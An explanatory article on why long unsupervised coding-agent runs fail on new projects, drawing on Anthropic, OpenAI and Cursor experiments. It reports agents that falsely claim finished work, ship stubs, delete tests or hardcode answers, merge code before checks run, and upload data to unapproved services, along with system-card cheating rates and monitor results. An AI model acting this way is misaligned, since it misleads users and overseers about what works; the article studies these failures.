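# How long autonomous coding sessions fail on new software projects

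## How an agent builds software without supervision

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and acts on the results in a loop. An ordinary program called the harness gives the model its tools, standing instructions and rules for when to continue or stop. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two widely used coding agents. People first gave agents small jobs and watched them work. As of late 2026, some users leave them to work alone overnight, and the companies that make them have let them work for days.

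A run is one unsupervised attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final code. Many runs are maintenance, in which the agent fixes, changes or extends an existing codebase. A new project, which programmers also call greenfield work, begins with an empty or nearly empty folder and a specification of what the software must do. The specification can be two sentences or hundreds of pages long. The agent has to produce everything else and usually has to judge for itself when the program is finished.

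### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex works. The harness, the program that calls the model, assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use, a description of the working folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as run a command. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. When a reply contains no tool call, the harness treats the work as finished and returns control to the user.

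Suppose the owner of a small physiotherapy clinic types two sentences: "Build a website where clients can book appointments with our three therapists. Staff should be able to see and cancel bookings." The agent's first tool call lists the contents of the folder, which is empty. The agent then writes a short plan for a database of therapists and time slots, a page for clients, and a page for staff behind a login. It creates the first files and starts the server, which crashes because a library is missing. The error text is added to the prompt, and the agent replies with a command that installs the library. Later the agent writes some tests, small programs that make a booking and check that it appears in the database. One test fails because cancelling an appointment leaves its slot marked as taken. The agent edits the code and runs the tests again, and they pass. After a hundred or so rounds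 of this, the agent submits a message saying that the booking site is ready and explaining how to start it.

OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* summarizes the same cycle in seven steps: plan, edit, run tools, observe the results, repair failures, update the notes, and repeat. The list has no step for stopping. In the basic loop, the run ends when the model writes a message instead of another tool call, and nothing checks whether the work is complete.

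That makes the end of a session prone to failure, even with recent models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to a model released in November 2026, warns developers that the model sometimes ends its turn on long tasks before the work is done. It may list what remains, offer to continue, or stop at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout, and it does so more often when developers set it to use less effort. If the clinic's owner is at the keyboard, they can accept an offer to "add the staff page next" with one reply, but in an unsupervised run nobody replies, so the clinic's site is left without a staff page.

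Harness designers can partly take over the decision about when to stop from the model. One popular method, the Ralph loop, is a short script that restarts the agent repeatedly, each time with the next unfinished task from a list. Codex has a command with a similar purpose. According to Noqta's *OpenAI's Codex CLI Adds /goal Command for Long-Horizon Autonomous Coding* (2026), it keeps the agent working until either the agent itself judges the goal met or its budget of tokens (the words and word-pieces that a model reads and writes) runs out.

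### How long runs last

Osmani (2026) points out in *Long-running Agents* that "long-running" has several meanings. It can describe the size of the task, measured by the time a person would need for it. The research organisation METR tracks size this way, by estimating the length of task that a model completes half the time. The term can also describe how long the agent's own process runs. The two can differ, since an agent might spend ten hours on work that would take a person an afternoon, or finish a person's week of work in a morning. Run lengths measure only how long the process runs, so a high figure does not prove a large result.

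Most runs have been short. The AI Engineer's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, using figures from 2025, reports that most Codex tasks take between one and thirty minutes, with a maximum of seven hours. OpenAI's later guide describes an uninterrupted run of about 25 hours. By July 2026, overnight runs had become routine at some firms. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a research executive at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says Claude Fable 5 is the first Claude model he would trust to run through the night. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) reports a multi-day build of a first-person shooter over more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing.

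The longest recent example comes from Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to produce a prototype operating system with drivers, windows, a login screen and an installer, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable e Mythos 5.2* adds that the work began from an empty folder and that the result starts up on a laptop. This is one success that the vendor chose to show, so it doesn't indicate how many such attempts fail. Eight days of work by a thousand agents can't be compared directly with eight days by a single agent. Calendar time can also overstate how long an agent works. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns Codex into an always-on coding agent that watches your screen* quotes OpenAI as saying that Codex can schedule its own future work and wake up to continue a project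 "potentially across days or weeks", but such a project may consist mostly of waiting.

### Carrying work past the context window

A model's context window limits the total amount of text it can read and write in a single call. The loop steadily fills this window because every command and its output stay in the prompt. If the clinic's prompt starts at 10,000 tokens and each round adds 2,000, a window of 200,000 tokens is full after 95 rounds, and a window of a million after 495. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user.

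The harness also resends the entire prompt in every round, so the model processes nearly ten million tokens over those 95 rounds. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. The model's computation grows closer to linearly, but only because the servers can reuse their work on the unchanged part of the prompt. Osmani describes "context rot", a decline in the model's performance as the context window fills, which begins well before the hard limit.

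The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier parts of the run with a summary and the same agent continues from there. In early versions of Codex the user had to ask for this, but it now happens automatically once the prompt passes a set length. Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, says that earlier models sometimes lost coherence because OpenAI had not trained them to expect such summaries, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first Codex model trained across several context windows.

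Better training doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes discarding text as an irreversible decision, which the harness makes when nobody knows which parts later work will need. In the clinic's run, the agent might decide in round 20 to store all times in Universal Time. The summary in round 95 records that the database is finished but omits how times are stored. In round 150 the agent writes the reminder emails assuming the stored times are local, and in summer every British client gets a reminder for the wrong hour. Anthropic's hosted service keeps a complete log of the run outside the window so that the harness can fetch earlier events, but the agent still needs some reason to look for them.

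A context reset is more drastic than compaction. The harness starts a fresh agent with an empty context window and gives it a written handover. In an engineering post on harness design, Anthropic explains why it once needed both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its own estimate of the window's limit, a tendency engineers nicknamed "context anxiety". Resets stopped this where compaction had not, but they used more tokens and added delay and complexity. Claude Opus 4.5, the next model the company tried in that harness, did not have this tendency, so the resets were no longer needed. A single model release can therefore make findings about how runs fail out of date.

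Whichever method the harness uses, important information is safest in a file. A talk summary from the AI Engineer conference (2026) describes how one agent first turns a vague request into lasting files, including a list of features that later agents work through. OpenAI's 25-hour run relied on four documents: a specification, a plan with checks for each milestone, a set of working instructions, and a running record of status and decisions. Version control, usually the program Git, stores successive states of the code so that a fresh agent can see and undo its predecessor's changes.

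Some models benefit more from such notes than others. When Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 play the card game *Slay the Spire*, access to files for its own notes improved its play three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Notes are also less useful when the agent writing them makes mistakes. If the first agent marks "staff can cancel bookings" as done when it isn't, every later agent starts from that mistake.

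### What an empty folder leaves out

An existing codebase already contains answers to many of the questions that come up when changing it. In *How we turn raw Customer Bug Reports into merged PRs*, the security company Abnormal describes a customer whose dashboard searches kept coming up empty. Before the coding agent changed anything, Abnormal's system produced a plan that named the two files to change, the command that runs the relevant tests, the team that should review the result and the things to leave alone. Short files in the codebase record where the important code is and which product decisions the teams have settled. The agent made the change in under eight minutes.

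The clinic's agent has no architecture to follow, so it must decide whether to enforce the rule "one client per slot" in the page that the client sees, in the server, or in the database. Every later feature will depend on that choice. The agent also has no conventions to follow. In an old codebase, it could look at a neighbouring file to see how the program stores times or reports errors, but here it wrote that file itself an hour ago, or an earlier agent wrote it and the current one has never read it.

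The lack of existing tests may matter most. In maintenance, tests already in the project fail when a change breaks something that used to work, and they reflect someone else's understanding of the program. In a new project, the agent often writes the tests itself. If it has misunderstood the request, it can build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test, and the test will pass.

The agent also has to handle edge cases. A client might cancel five minutes before the appointment, a therapist might go on leave with a full diary, or two clients might click on the same slot at the same moment. A booking system that has been in use for five years already has ways of handling such cases, many of them learned from complaints. The owner's two sentences cover none of these cases. A longer specification would help, and some harnesses have a separate agent write one first, but that agent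 also has to guess what the owner wants. Starting from an empty folder does have one advantage, since the agent has no existing behaviour to break.

### Grading the finished work

Visible tests are automated checks that the agent can run while it works and use to correct its code. They are weak evidence that the finished program works, because the agent can adjust the code until they pass. Researchers therefore hold back a second set, the hidden tests, and run them on the finished program. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, grades each repair this way. For a new project, the specification must also fix in advance the details that hidden tests rely on, such as which address to call or which button to press. Otherwise, a sound program can fail because it put the button somewhere else.

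A browser-driving agent avoids some of that rigidity. It opens the running application, clicks through it as a user would and reports what goes wrong. Anthropic has used one, though its engineers found that the agent at first tested superficially and dismissed real faults it had noticed. A human user is still the best judge of whether the application is useful, but is too slow and expensive to grade hundreds of runs. Hu's harness separates the tests that the coding agent runs as it works from an independent evaluation afterwards.

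The same code can pass or fail depending on the grader. The clinic's server checks whether a slot is free and then saves the booking. If the two clients request the same slot within a few milliseconds of each other, the server may check both requests before it saves either booking, and so accept both. The agent's own tests miss this fault because they make one booking at a time, and a browser-driving agent with a single window open misses it too. A hidden test that sends two requests at once exposes it. Without such a test, the receptionist will discover the fault when both clients arrive for the same appointment.

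Evaluators must also choose how to score the tests. If the clinic's site passes 38 of 40 hidden tests, it scores 95% by share of tests passed but zero under an all-or-nothing rule. The gap between the two measures widens as programs get larger. If a program has *n* requirements and the agent meets each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected share met is *p*, but the chance of meeting all of them is *p* to the power *n*. With 40 requirements, 95% reliability on each gives a 13% chance of a perfect program, and 99% gives 67%. The formula is only a rough guide because real faults cluster (a broken login can make ten tests fail together).

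The share of tests passed is most useful when no agent passes them all and researchers still want to distinguish programs that nearly work from those that mostly fail. But it usually gives a test for double bookings the same weight as a test for the page title. The strict rule, which requires a program to pass every test, is closer to measuring what the owner wants to know, whether the clinic can open with this program on Monday. However, a good program can fail under that rule because of one badly written test.

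Researchers must also say how many attempts they allow. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that pass the grader. The AI Engineer reports that OpenAI's codex-1 model solved 72.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on the first attempt and 83.8% when it had eight. Extra attempts didn't help more because the model failed some tasks repeatedly. With a 72.1% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved nearly all of them in eight. An agent left to work overnight gets one attempt, so the lower figure is the relevant one.

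### Ways a run can fail

A run that hits its time limit fails visibly, but a final message that reports success can hide most of the other failures. A single run may contain several of these other failures.

- Premature termination: the agent chooses to stop before the work is complete.
- Running out of time or budget: an outside limit ends the run, and whatever is in the folder at that moment becomes the submission.
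- Stubs: a placeholder looks like a feature but does not perform its function, such as a "send reminder" button that shows a tick and sends nothing.
- Unconnected features: the parts exist and nothing joins them. The staff page has a cancel button and the server has a cancel function, but the button never calls it.
- Poor self-verification: the agent checks its own work before submitting it, but checks too little or excuses what it finds.
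- Reward hacking: the agent scores well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure, for instance by deleting a failing test or writing code that returns the exact answer a test expects.
- Drift: over repeated summaries the original goal loses detail, and the agent ends up pursuing something slightly different.
- Wrong guesses: the request leaves a point open, and the agent settles it in a way the user did not want.
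- Structural decay: the program works, but each addition copies or tangles what was there before, so that the next change takes more effort and breaks more.

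## Web applications built in hours: Anthropic's experiments and a 25-hour Codex run

### A clone of claude.ai

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which engineers gave Claude requests such as "build a clone of claude.ai", the company's chat website, and ran it in a loop across many context windows. Compaction carried the work from each window to the next. Even Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best coding model, fell short of a production-quality web application, and the engineers kept seeing the same few failures.

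The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once. It often filled its context window partway through a feature, so the next session began with half-written code and no notes. The agent then had to guess what it had been doing, and spent much of the new session getting the basic application to run again. Later in a project, the agent would start a new session, see that much of the application already worked, and declare the job done too early.

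It also marked features as finished without testing them properly. It ran checks such as unit tests (which exercise one small piece of code) or requests sent straight to the server from the command line, but neither tests the page that a user sees. A chat server can return a correct response to such a request while the "send" button on the page does nothing.

The engineers' remedy starts with an initializer agent, which is the same model with the same tools and a different opening prompt. It expands the user's sentence into a file of more than 200 features, writes a script that starts the server, opens a progress log and makes the first Git commit. Each entry in the file describes something a user can do and the steps for checking it. For the "New Chat" button, the steps are to click it, confirm that a new conversation exists, look for the welcome screen and find the conversation in the sidebar.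 Each entry also has a "passes" field that starts as false.

A coding agent takes over from there and works on one feature at a time. At the start of a session it reads the progress log and the Git history, picks the most important feature that still fails, starts the server and runs a basic test by opening a chat, sending a message and getting a reply. If the previous session left the application broken, the agent repairs it before adding anything. When it finishes, it commits the code with a descriptive message and updates the log. If 140 of 200 features are still marked as failing, the agent can see that the project isn't finished.

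All this depends on the agent not tampering with the list, so the engineers told it to change only the "passes" field in the file and warned strongly that deleting or rewriting tests was unacceptable. They stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. They also told the agent to test through an automated browser, as a user would, and Anthropic reports that this improved its performance dramatically. But the agent couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

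Working this way is slow. The instructions for *autonomous coding*, a packaged version of the demonstration, allow 5 to 15 minutes for each coding session. At one feature per session, 200 features would take between 17 and 50 hours.

Anthropic did not publish how many of the 200 features worked in the end or how often each failure occurred. SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of runs lasting hours, does count failures. In Anthropic's design, the same agent writes each feature, tests it and sets its flag to true, so the list is only as reliable as the agent's own checking.

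That checking can go badly wrong. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a case on a live website. Meiklejohn had told Claude to write tests for every new behaviour, and ended up with 154 tests, none of which covered the site's core flow. Claude had also set up automatic checks on each change to the code, but it merged its changes before the checks had begun, so the rule against merging faulty code had nothing to act on.

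### An agent judging its own work

Anthropic's March 2026 follow-up, *Harness design for long-running application development*, discusses the problem of self-checking and the "context anxiety" of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To the user, context anxiety can look just like a model declaring the job done in a fresh session, because both leave an unfinished program and a closing message.

The causes differ, however. An agent in a fresh session underestimates how much work remains, which a feature list can correct. Context anxiety comes from the agent's estimate of how much space is left in its context window, and it can persist after compaction because the same agent continues.

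Most of the follow-up concerns agents' evaluations of their own work, which they tended to praise confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Anthropic found this tendency strongest in visual design, where no test can settle whether a page looks good, but agents also showed poor judgment on tasks with checkable results.

The engineer who ran the experiments first tried using a separate evaluator on web page design. A generator agent made a page, and an evaluator agent opened it in a browser, took screenshots, scored it and wrote a critique for the next version. Both agents had the same four criteria: coherence of the design, originality, craft (such as spacing and contrast) and ease of use. The engineer gave the most weight to coherence and originality because Claude already did well on craft and ease of use, and used a few examples with detailed scores to bring the evaluator's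 scoring closer to their own preferences. Each run produced 5 to 15 versions and took up to four hours.

Scores generally rose and then levelled off, though the engineer sometimes preferred a middle version to the last one. In a run on a website for a Dutch art museum, the generator had produced a polished dark landing page by the ninth version. For the tenth, it discarded that design and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms. Even the first versions, made before any critique, looked better than pages made without the criteria, so some of the improvement came from the wording of the criteria rather than the separate judge's feedback.

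Anthropic found it far easier to tune a standalone evaluator to be sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. The evaluator needs this tuning because it is also a language model and by default is generous to work that language models produce. Once it is tuned, the generator has specific complaints to respond to.

### A game maker, built twice

The engineer used three agents to build whole applications. One of them, a planner, expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The engineer told it to be ambitious about scope but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a wrong decision would affect everything built on it.

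A builder then worked through the specification one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. After each sprint an evaluator clicked through the running application, tested the server and the database, and scored product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the builder received a report of what was wrong.

The specification was deliberately short on detail, so the builder and the evaluator also had to agree before each sprint on what "done" would mean. They did this by exchanging files. The agreement for the level editor alone had 27 criteria.

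The engineer then asked Opus 4.5 to build a program for making retro two-dimensional games, with a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that make up the game), character behaviours and a mode for playing the result. A single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full harness took 6 hours and cost $200.

At first the single agent's program looked about right. It had the editors, though the panels left most of the screen empty and there were no instructions to create sprites and characters before filling a level. But in play mode, the characters appeared and nothing responded to input. The code connecting the characters' definitions to the running game was broken, and the interface didn't show where.

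In the harness run, the planner turned the same sentence into 16 features spread over ten sprints. It added animation, sound, an AI-assisted level designer and shareable links. The engineer could move a character around and play the game, which was the main thing the cheaper version lacked. But the character overlapped with a platform after landing on it, one level contained a wall too high to jump, and the interface still didn't explain that sprites and characters had to be created first.

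*Harness design for long-running application development* lists three of the bugs that the evaluator caught along the way, and they show how a feature can exist in the code and still not work:

- A tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the drag began and ended. The function for filling the whole area existed, but releasing the mouse button didn't trigger it properly.
- The delete key did nothing to a selected character, because the code required two things to be set and clicking on the character set only one.
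- The server rejected requests to reorder the frames of an animation. It read the word "reorder" in the address as the number of a frame, because the code listed its addresses in the wrong order.

Each of these takes only a small fix once someone has found the cause. A builder reviewing its own code can easily miss them because all the expected functions are present.

The evaluator needed a lot of tuning before it could find such things. In early runs it skipped edge cases, and when it found bugs it justified approving the work anyway. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts they disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable. Even then the evaluator missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features. The tuning also makes the evaluator's approval weaker evidence, because the engineer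 who judged the finished game had trained the evaluator to agree with them.

The two games differ greatly, but the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect, because the harness run also had a planner, written agreements, 18 times as much time and 22 times as much money. A single agent told to play its own game before stopping might have noticed that the controls didn't work. The engineer reports only one build of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

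### Removing parts of the harness

Anthropic's engineer then tried to make the harness cheaper by removing parts of it. The engineer reasoned that every part rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that newer models may have made some of those assumptions false. The first attempt removed many parts at once. The results got worse, and the engineer couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this work.

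The engineer had already dropped context resets because Opus 4.5 could work through a whole build in one continuous session. Anthropic later called the resets "dead weight". With Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed the sprints, and the builder still worked coherently for more than two hours.

The evaluator now reviewed the application after the builder had finished a full pass, instead of after every sprint. Opus 4.6 could reliably do some jobs alone that Opus 4.5 could not, and for those the evaluator only added cost. It still found real gaps in harder parts of a build.

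The engineer also kept the planner. Without it, the builder started coding straight away and produced an application with fewer features. A user can easily overlook this shortfall, because everything in a small application may work. With a written specification, the evaluator can report a missing feature as a fault. But the planner also makes the job bigger, which gives the builder more to get wrong, and it may add features the user doesn't want. The game maker had AI features because the engineer had told the planner to look for places to add them.

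### The music program

The engineer tested the slimmer harness with Opus 4.6 and the prompt "Build a fully featured DAW in the browser using the Web Audio API." A DAW (digital audio workstation) is a program for composing, recording and mixing music. The run took just under four hours, which *Harness design for long-running application development* breaks down as follows.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
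|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First review | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second review | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third review | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

The three reviews together cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. The two further rounds of building cost another $42.77, so over 40% of the total was spent after the builder handed over its first version.

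In the first review, the evaluator praised the program's design and its built-in AI agent but reported that several central features were only for show. The user couldn't drag a clip of music along the timeline, and there were no panels for playing the instruments or visual editors for sound effects. The evaluator noted that the specification explicitly asked for these features and that a music program is hardly usable without them.

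After another hour of building, some features were still stubs. The record button switched on and off, but the program captured no sound from the microphone. Users still couldn't split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge, and the effects had sliders where the evaluator expected graphs. Anthropic doesn't report what the third review found, so it's unclear whether the finished program could record.

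The engineer considered the result far from a professional tool, but it had a working timeline, mixer and playback controls. The built-in agent could also compose a short piece when asked. It set the tempo and key, wrote a melody and a drum track, adjusted the mixer and added reverb. The evaluator was less help here because Claude can't hear, so it couldn't judge how good the music was.

Anthropic still separates building from judging. Martin (2026), in *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, recommends that a builder send its work to a judge with a separate context, which checks it against a goal or a list of criteria and returns feedback until the work passes. Claude Code now has a goals feature in which a separate evaluator decides whether the work is done. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's advice that such a goal should include one measurable end state, how Claude should prove it, and anything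 that must not change along the way.

A goal of this kind is only as reliable as its check. "All tests pass" would have been a measurable end state for Meiklejohn's website, but 154 passing tests would have met it even though none of them tested the core flow.

### OpenAI's 25-hour design tool

In OpenAI's 25-hour run, a person supplied the detailed specification and the model checked its own work. An OpenAI employee gave GPT-5.3-Codex an empty folder, full access and the job of building a design tool, with reasoning set to "Extra High". The model used about 13 million tokens and generated about 30,000 lines of code, which is more than 400 tokens per line. A line of code is perhaps ten tokens long, so the model must have used nearly all the tokens for other things, such as reading files, planning and running checks.

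The specification, one of four files that kept the model on course, was meant to prevent it from building "something impressive but wrong". It listed the goals, what to leave out, performance constraints and the required deliverables. A "done when" section named the checks to pass and a demonstration to perform.

Codex turned this into a plan with milestones small enough to complete in one pass through its loop. If a milestone's checks failed, the agent had to fix the fault before moving on. The plan also recorded past decisions so that the agent wouldn't keep reversing them. The working instructions required it to keep each change within the current milestone. Because of the running record, the employee could leave for hours and still find out what had happened.

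The checks included a linter, which looks for bad style and common mistakes, and a type checker, which looks for parts of the code that pass each other the wrong kind of data. The agent also ran tests, built the program and tried out its export function. These commands took the place of Anthropic's evaluator. Commands don't reason their way into excusing a failure, as the evaluator did in its early runs, but they detect only the problems they were written to detect. The rectangle tool in the game maker, for example, would probably have passed a linter and a type checker.

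OpenAI lists ten groups of features in the result, including drawing and editing on a canvas, live collaboration, a replayable version history, pinned comments, clickable prototypes and export to working web code. The employee called it "not perfect or production-ready" but judged the run a success because the agent had followed the specification, kept to the task and repaired failures as it went.

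The evidence for that judgment is weaker than the amount of checking suggests. Linting, type checking and building show that code is well formed but reveal little about whether it meets the specification. The tests can show more, but the agent probably wrote them itself. OpenAI reports no hidden tests, no outside users and no count of the requirements the program met.

Live collaboration, for example, could have the same kind of hidden fault as the clinic's double bookings. OpenAI describes edits that appear across browser tabs, but a demonstration with one user wouldn't show whether edits get lost when two people move the same shape at once.

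The Codex run shows that a model can stay on one project for a full day and produce something a person can open and try. Comparing it with Anthropic's builds, which took four to six hours, can't show how the length of a run affects quality, because the models, specifications and programs also differed. In each case, an employee of the company selling the model both set up the run and judged the result.

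### How often agents falsely report finished work

These builds show agents handing over stubs and broken features, but not how often this happens. Companies now publish some related figures in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. Most of these figures cover a broad range of bad behaviour, and false reports are only one part of it.

For OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), researchers took real coding sessions from inside the company, cut them off partway, and had the model continue with simulated tools. An automated monitor then rated the model's final turn for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. It rated 0.01% of cases at level 3 for both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and none at level 4.

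GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on minor misbehaviour, including more often acting as though existing work was its own. That might mean taking credit for someone else's code, which would be a false report, or changing that code too freely, which would not.

In OpenAI's tests of agentic coding, GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about a quarter of a percent of coding tasks drawn from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and ...". OpenAI's examples include falsely reporting finished work by making up research results, and uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. OpenAI partly blames "overeagerness to complete the task".

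A risk of a quarter of a percent per task accumulates over the many tasks in a long build. If each of 200 coding sessions carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such incident would be about 39%. This is a rough illustration, since a session on a new web application may be more or less risky than a typical task at OpenAI.

The trend has since reversed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The drop in false reports may be larger or smaller, because the flags also cover other misbehaviour.

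In a narrower test, Anthropic gives models coding problems that are impossible to solve and measures how often they cheat. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a rate of 37.5% for that model and 45% for Opus 4.6. When the prompt told the models not to cheat, the rates fell to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic built these problems to elicit cheating, so the percentages don't show how often models cheat in ordinary work. But a long build can contain similar situations on a smaller scale. If an agent tests a music program in a browser with no microphone, it can't confirm that recording works. It can say so in its final message, or make the record button light up and mark the feature as done.

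## A web browser and a C compiler built by many agents

In the builds described so far, only one agent wrote code at a time, which is slow for a large program. An obvious way to speed this up is to have many agents work on the same code at once. Two companies published large experiments of this kind in early 2026. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, used hundreds of them to build a web browser. Anthropic used 16 to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run.

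### Agents of equal rank

Cursor's browser, FastRender, began as engineer Wilson Lin's side project. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a browser engine and then repeatedly telling it to keep going. The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing, often declared success far too early and got stuck on complicated details. Lin then split the work into tasks and manually started an agent on each. This produced more code but not much better results, partly because the agents couldn't communicate.

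For the next version, Lin gave the agents equal status and a shared file. Each agent was supposed to check the file to see what the others were doing, then claim a task and record its progress there. Two agents writing to the file at once could overwrite each other's entries, so an agent first had to take a lock, a marker that makes the others wait until it is released.

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor's 14 January 2026 announcement of the browser, Lin reports that agents held the lock on their shared file too long or did not release it. Some failed while holding it, and others edited the file without taking it. Even when the lock worked, the agents spent most of their time waiting for it, and twenty of them got through about as much work as two or three.

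Lin then removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, but the system rejected an agent's edit if another agent had changed the file in the meantime. This was more robust, but with nobody in charge, the agents still made small, safe changes, and none took on a hard problem or saw a feature through. An agent can tidy one function without interfering with the others, but making tables appear on the screen may mean changing the code that reads the page, the code that applies the styles and the code that positions each cell, with a risk of conflict each time.

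### Planners, workers and a judge

Cursor's solution was to give the agents different jobs. In the version that Lin announced in January, planners explored the code and created tasks, and workers carried them out without coordinating with each other. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started with fresh agents.

Lin's February follow-up describes several versions of this design. In one, a planner wrote the whole plan in advance and passed it to an executor, a lead agent responsible for carrying it out. Every round had to wait for its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't change when workers discovered new problems. Cursor therefore removed the judge and had the executor do the planning too. Besides planning, the executor had to research, hand out tasks, check on workers, review and merge their code, and decide when the job was finished. It started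 to sleep at random, do the coding itself, create only a few narrow tasks, and claim completion too early. Lin attributes this to the executor having too many jobs at once.

The final version has a root planner that is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. When part of the work is large enough, the planner starts a sub-planner for it, and the sub-planner can divide its part in the same way. Each worker does one task on its own copy of the code and sends a report to the planner that requested the task. The report includes any concerns and departures from the task, so a planner can create more work in response to a problem even if it had treated its part as finished. Cursor dropped an "integrator" agent that had checked and merged all the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. It is unclear from the two posts whether a judge took part in the browser's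 week-long run.

According to *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison's (2026) interview with Lin, about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, with around 300 on each large machine. Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it. Cursor also used long-running agents to migrate its own editor to a different framework, but the browser was the main test of the system.

Cursor accepted some broken code to keep this many agents busy. When Lin required every commit to be free of errors, a single typo could halt the whole system, as agents left their own tasks and got in each other's way trying to fix it. Without that rule, errors still appeared, but other agents soon fixed them, and Lin found that the error rate stayed small and steady. The follow-up suggests that such a system still needs an agent to take regular snapshots of the code and repair them before release.

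### What the published browser could do

Lin's announcement put the browser at over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put it at over three million lines in a post quoted in a Hacker News thread. Truell described a from-scratch rendering engine, which turns a page's code into a picture, and a custom engine for JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. He said the browser "kind of works".

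Two days after the announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the published code didn't compile. The compiler stopped with 34 errors, and none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. Recent changes had gone in even though the project's automatic checks were failing. Cursor hadn't supplied build instructions or identified a commit that worked. embedding-shapes proposed that such a claim should require, at minimum, a browser that compiles and displays a trivial page.

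embedding-shapes suspected that the agents had never run the compiler. Cursor's tolerance of errors is a likelier explanation. When Lin showed Willison a later run, its log included agents using the compiler to check their code. With hundreds of agents committing to the same project, almost any snapshot may contain somebody's half-finished change. Even so, Cursor could have repaired one snapshot before publishing it.

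Lin replied on Hacker News that the harness sometimes leaves the code incomplete but that it does converge, and merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build. embedding-shapes noticed that the author names in the commit history kept changing around that time, and suspected that a person had fixed the build by hand. In a follow-up, Lin credited the agents with the "vast majority" of the commits, so people may have made some of them. Readers in pavlov's thread said that another programmer had already got the browser running after two hours of fixing errors, and that some pages took a minute to load.

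In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post with the same title as Lin's, Willison (2026) describes following the new build instructions on a Mac and getting a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly correct, but the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. On Willison's blog, a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. Willison was impressed, and took the glitches as a sign that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing engine. In the interview a few days later, Lin loaded GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were all usable but a little slow.

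People also argued about whether the browser was built "from scratch". In the project's list of outside libraries, nindalf found two from Servo, an open-source browser engine. These libraries read a page's HTML (its content) and CSS (its styling). The list also included QuickJS, a JavaScript engine. pavlov called the browser a "non-functional wrapper for Servo", which was an exaggeration. Lin answered that the agents were writing the JavaScript engine, most of the page layout, the painting of the page and much else. But a library called Taffy handled flexbox and grid, two common methods of arranging a page, and the JavaScript engine used a copy of a parser from one of Lin's personal projects.

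Readers who ran the repaired browser also found that it didn't execute any JavaScript. Acid3, a standard test page, only displayed a message asking them to turn JavaScript on. Lin later told Willison that an agent had put the unfinished engine behind a setting and left it off. Another agent had added QuickJS as a stopgap because it needed a JavaScript engine before other agents had finished theirs. This is reasonable for a programmer on a large team, but someone has to remember to remove the stopgap.

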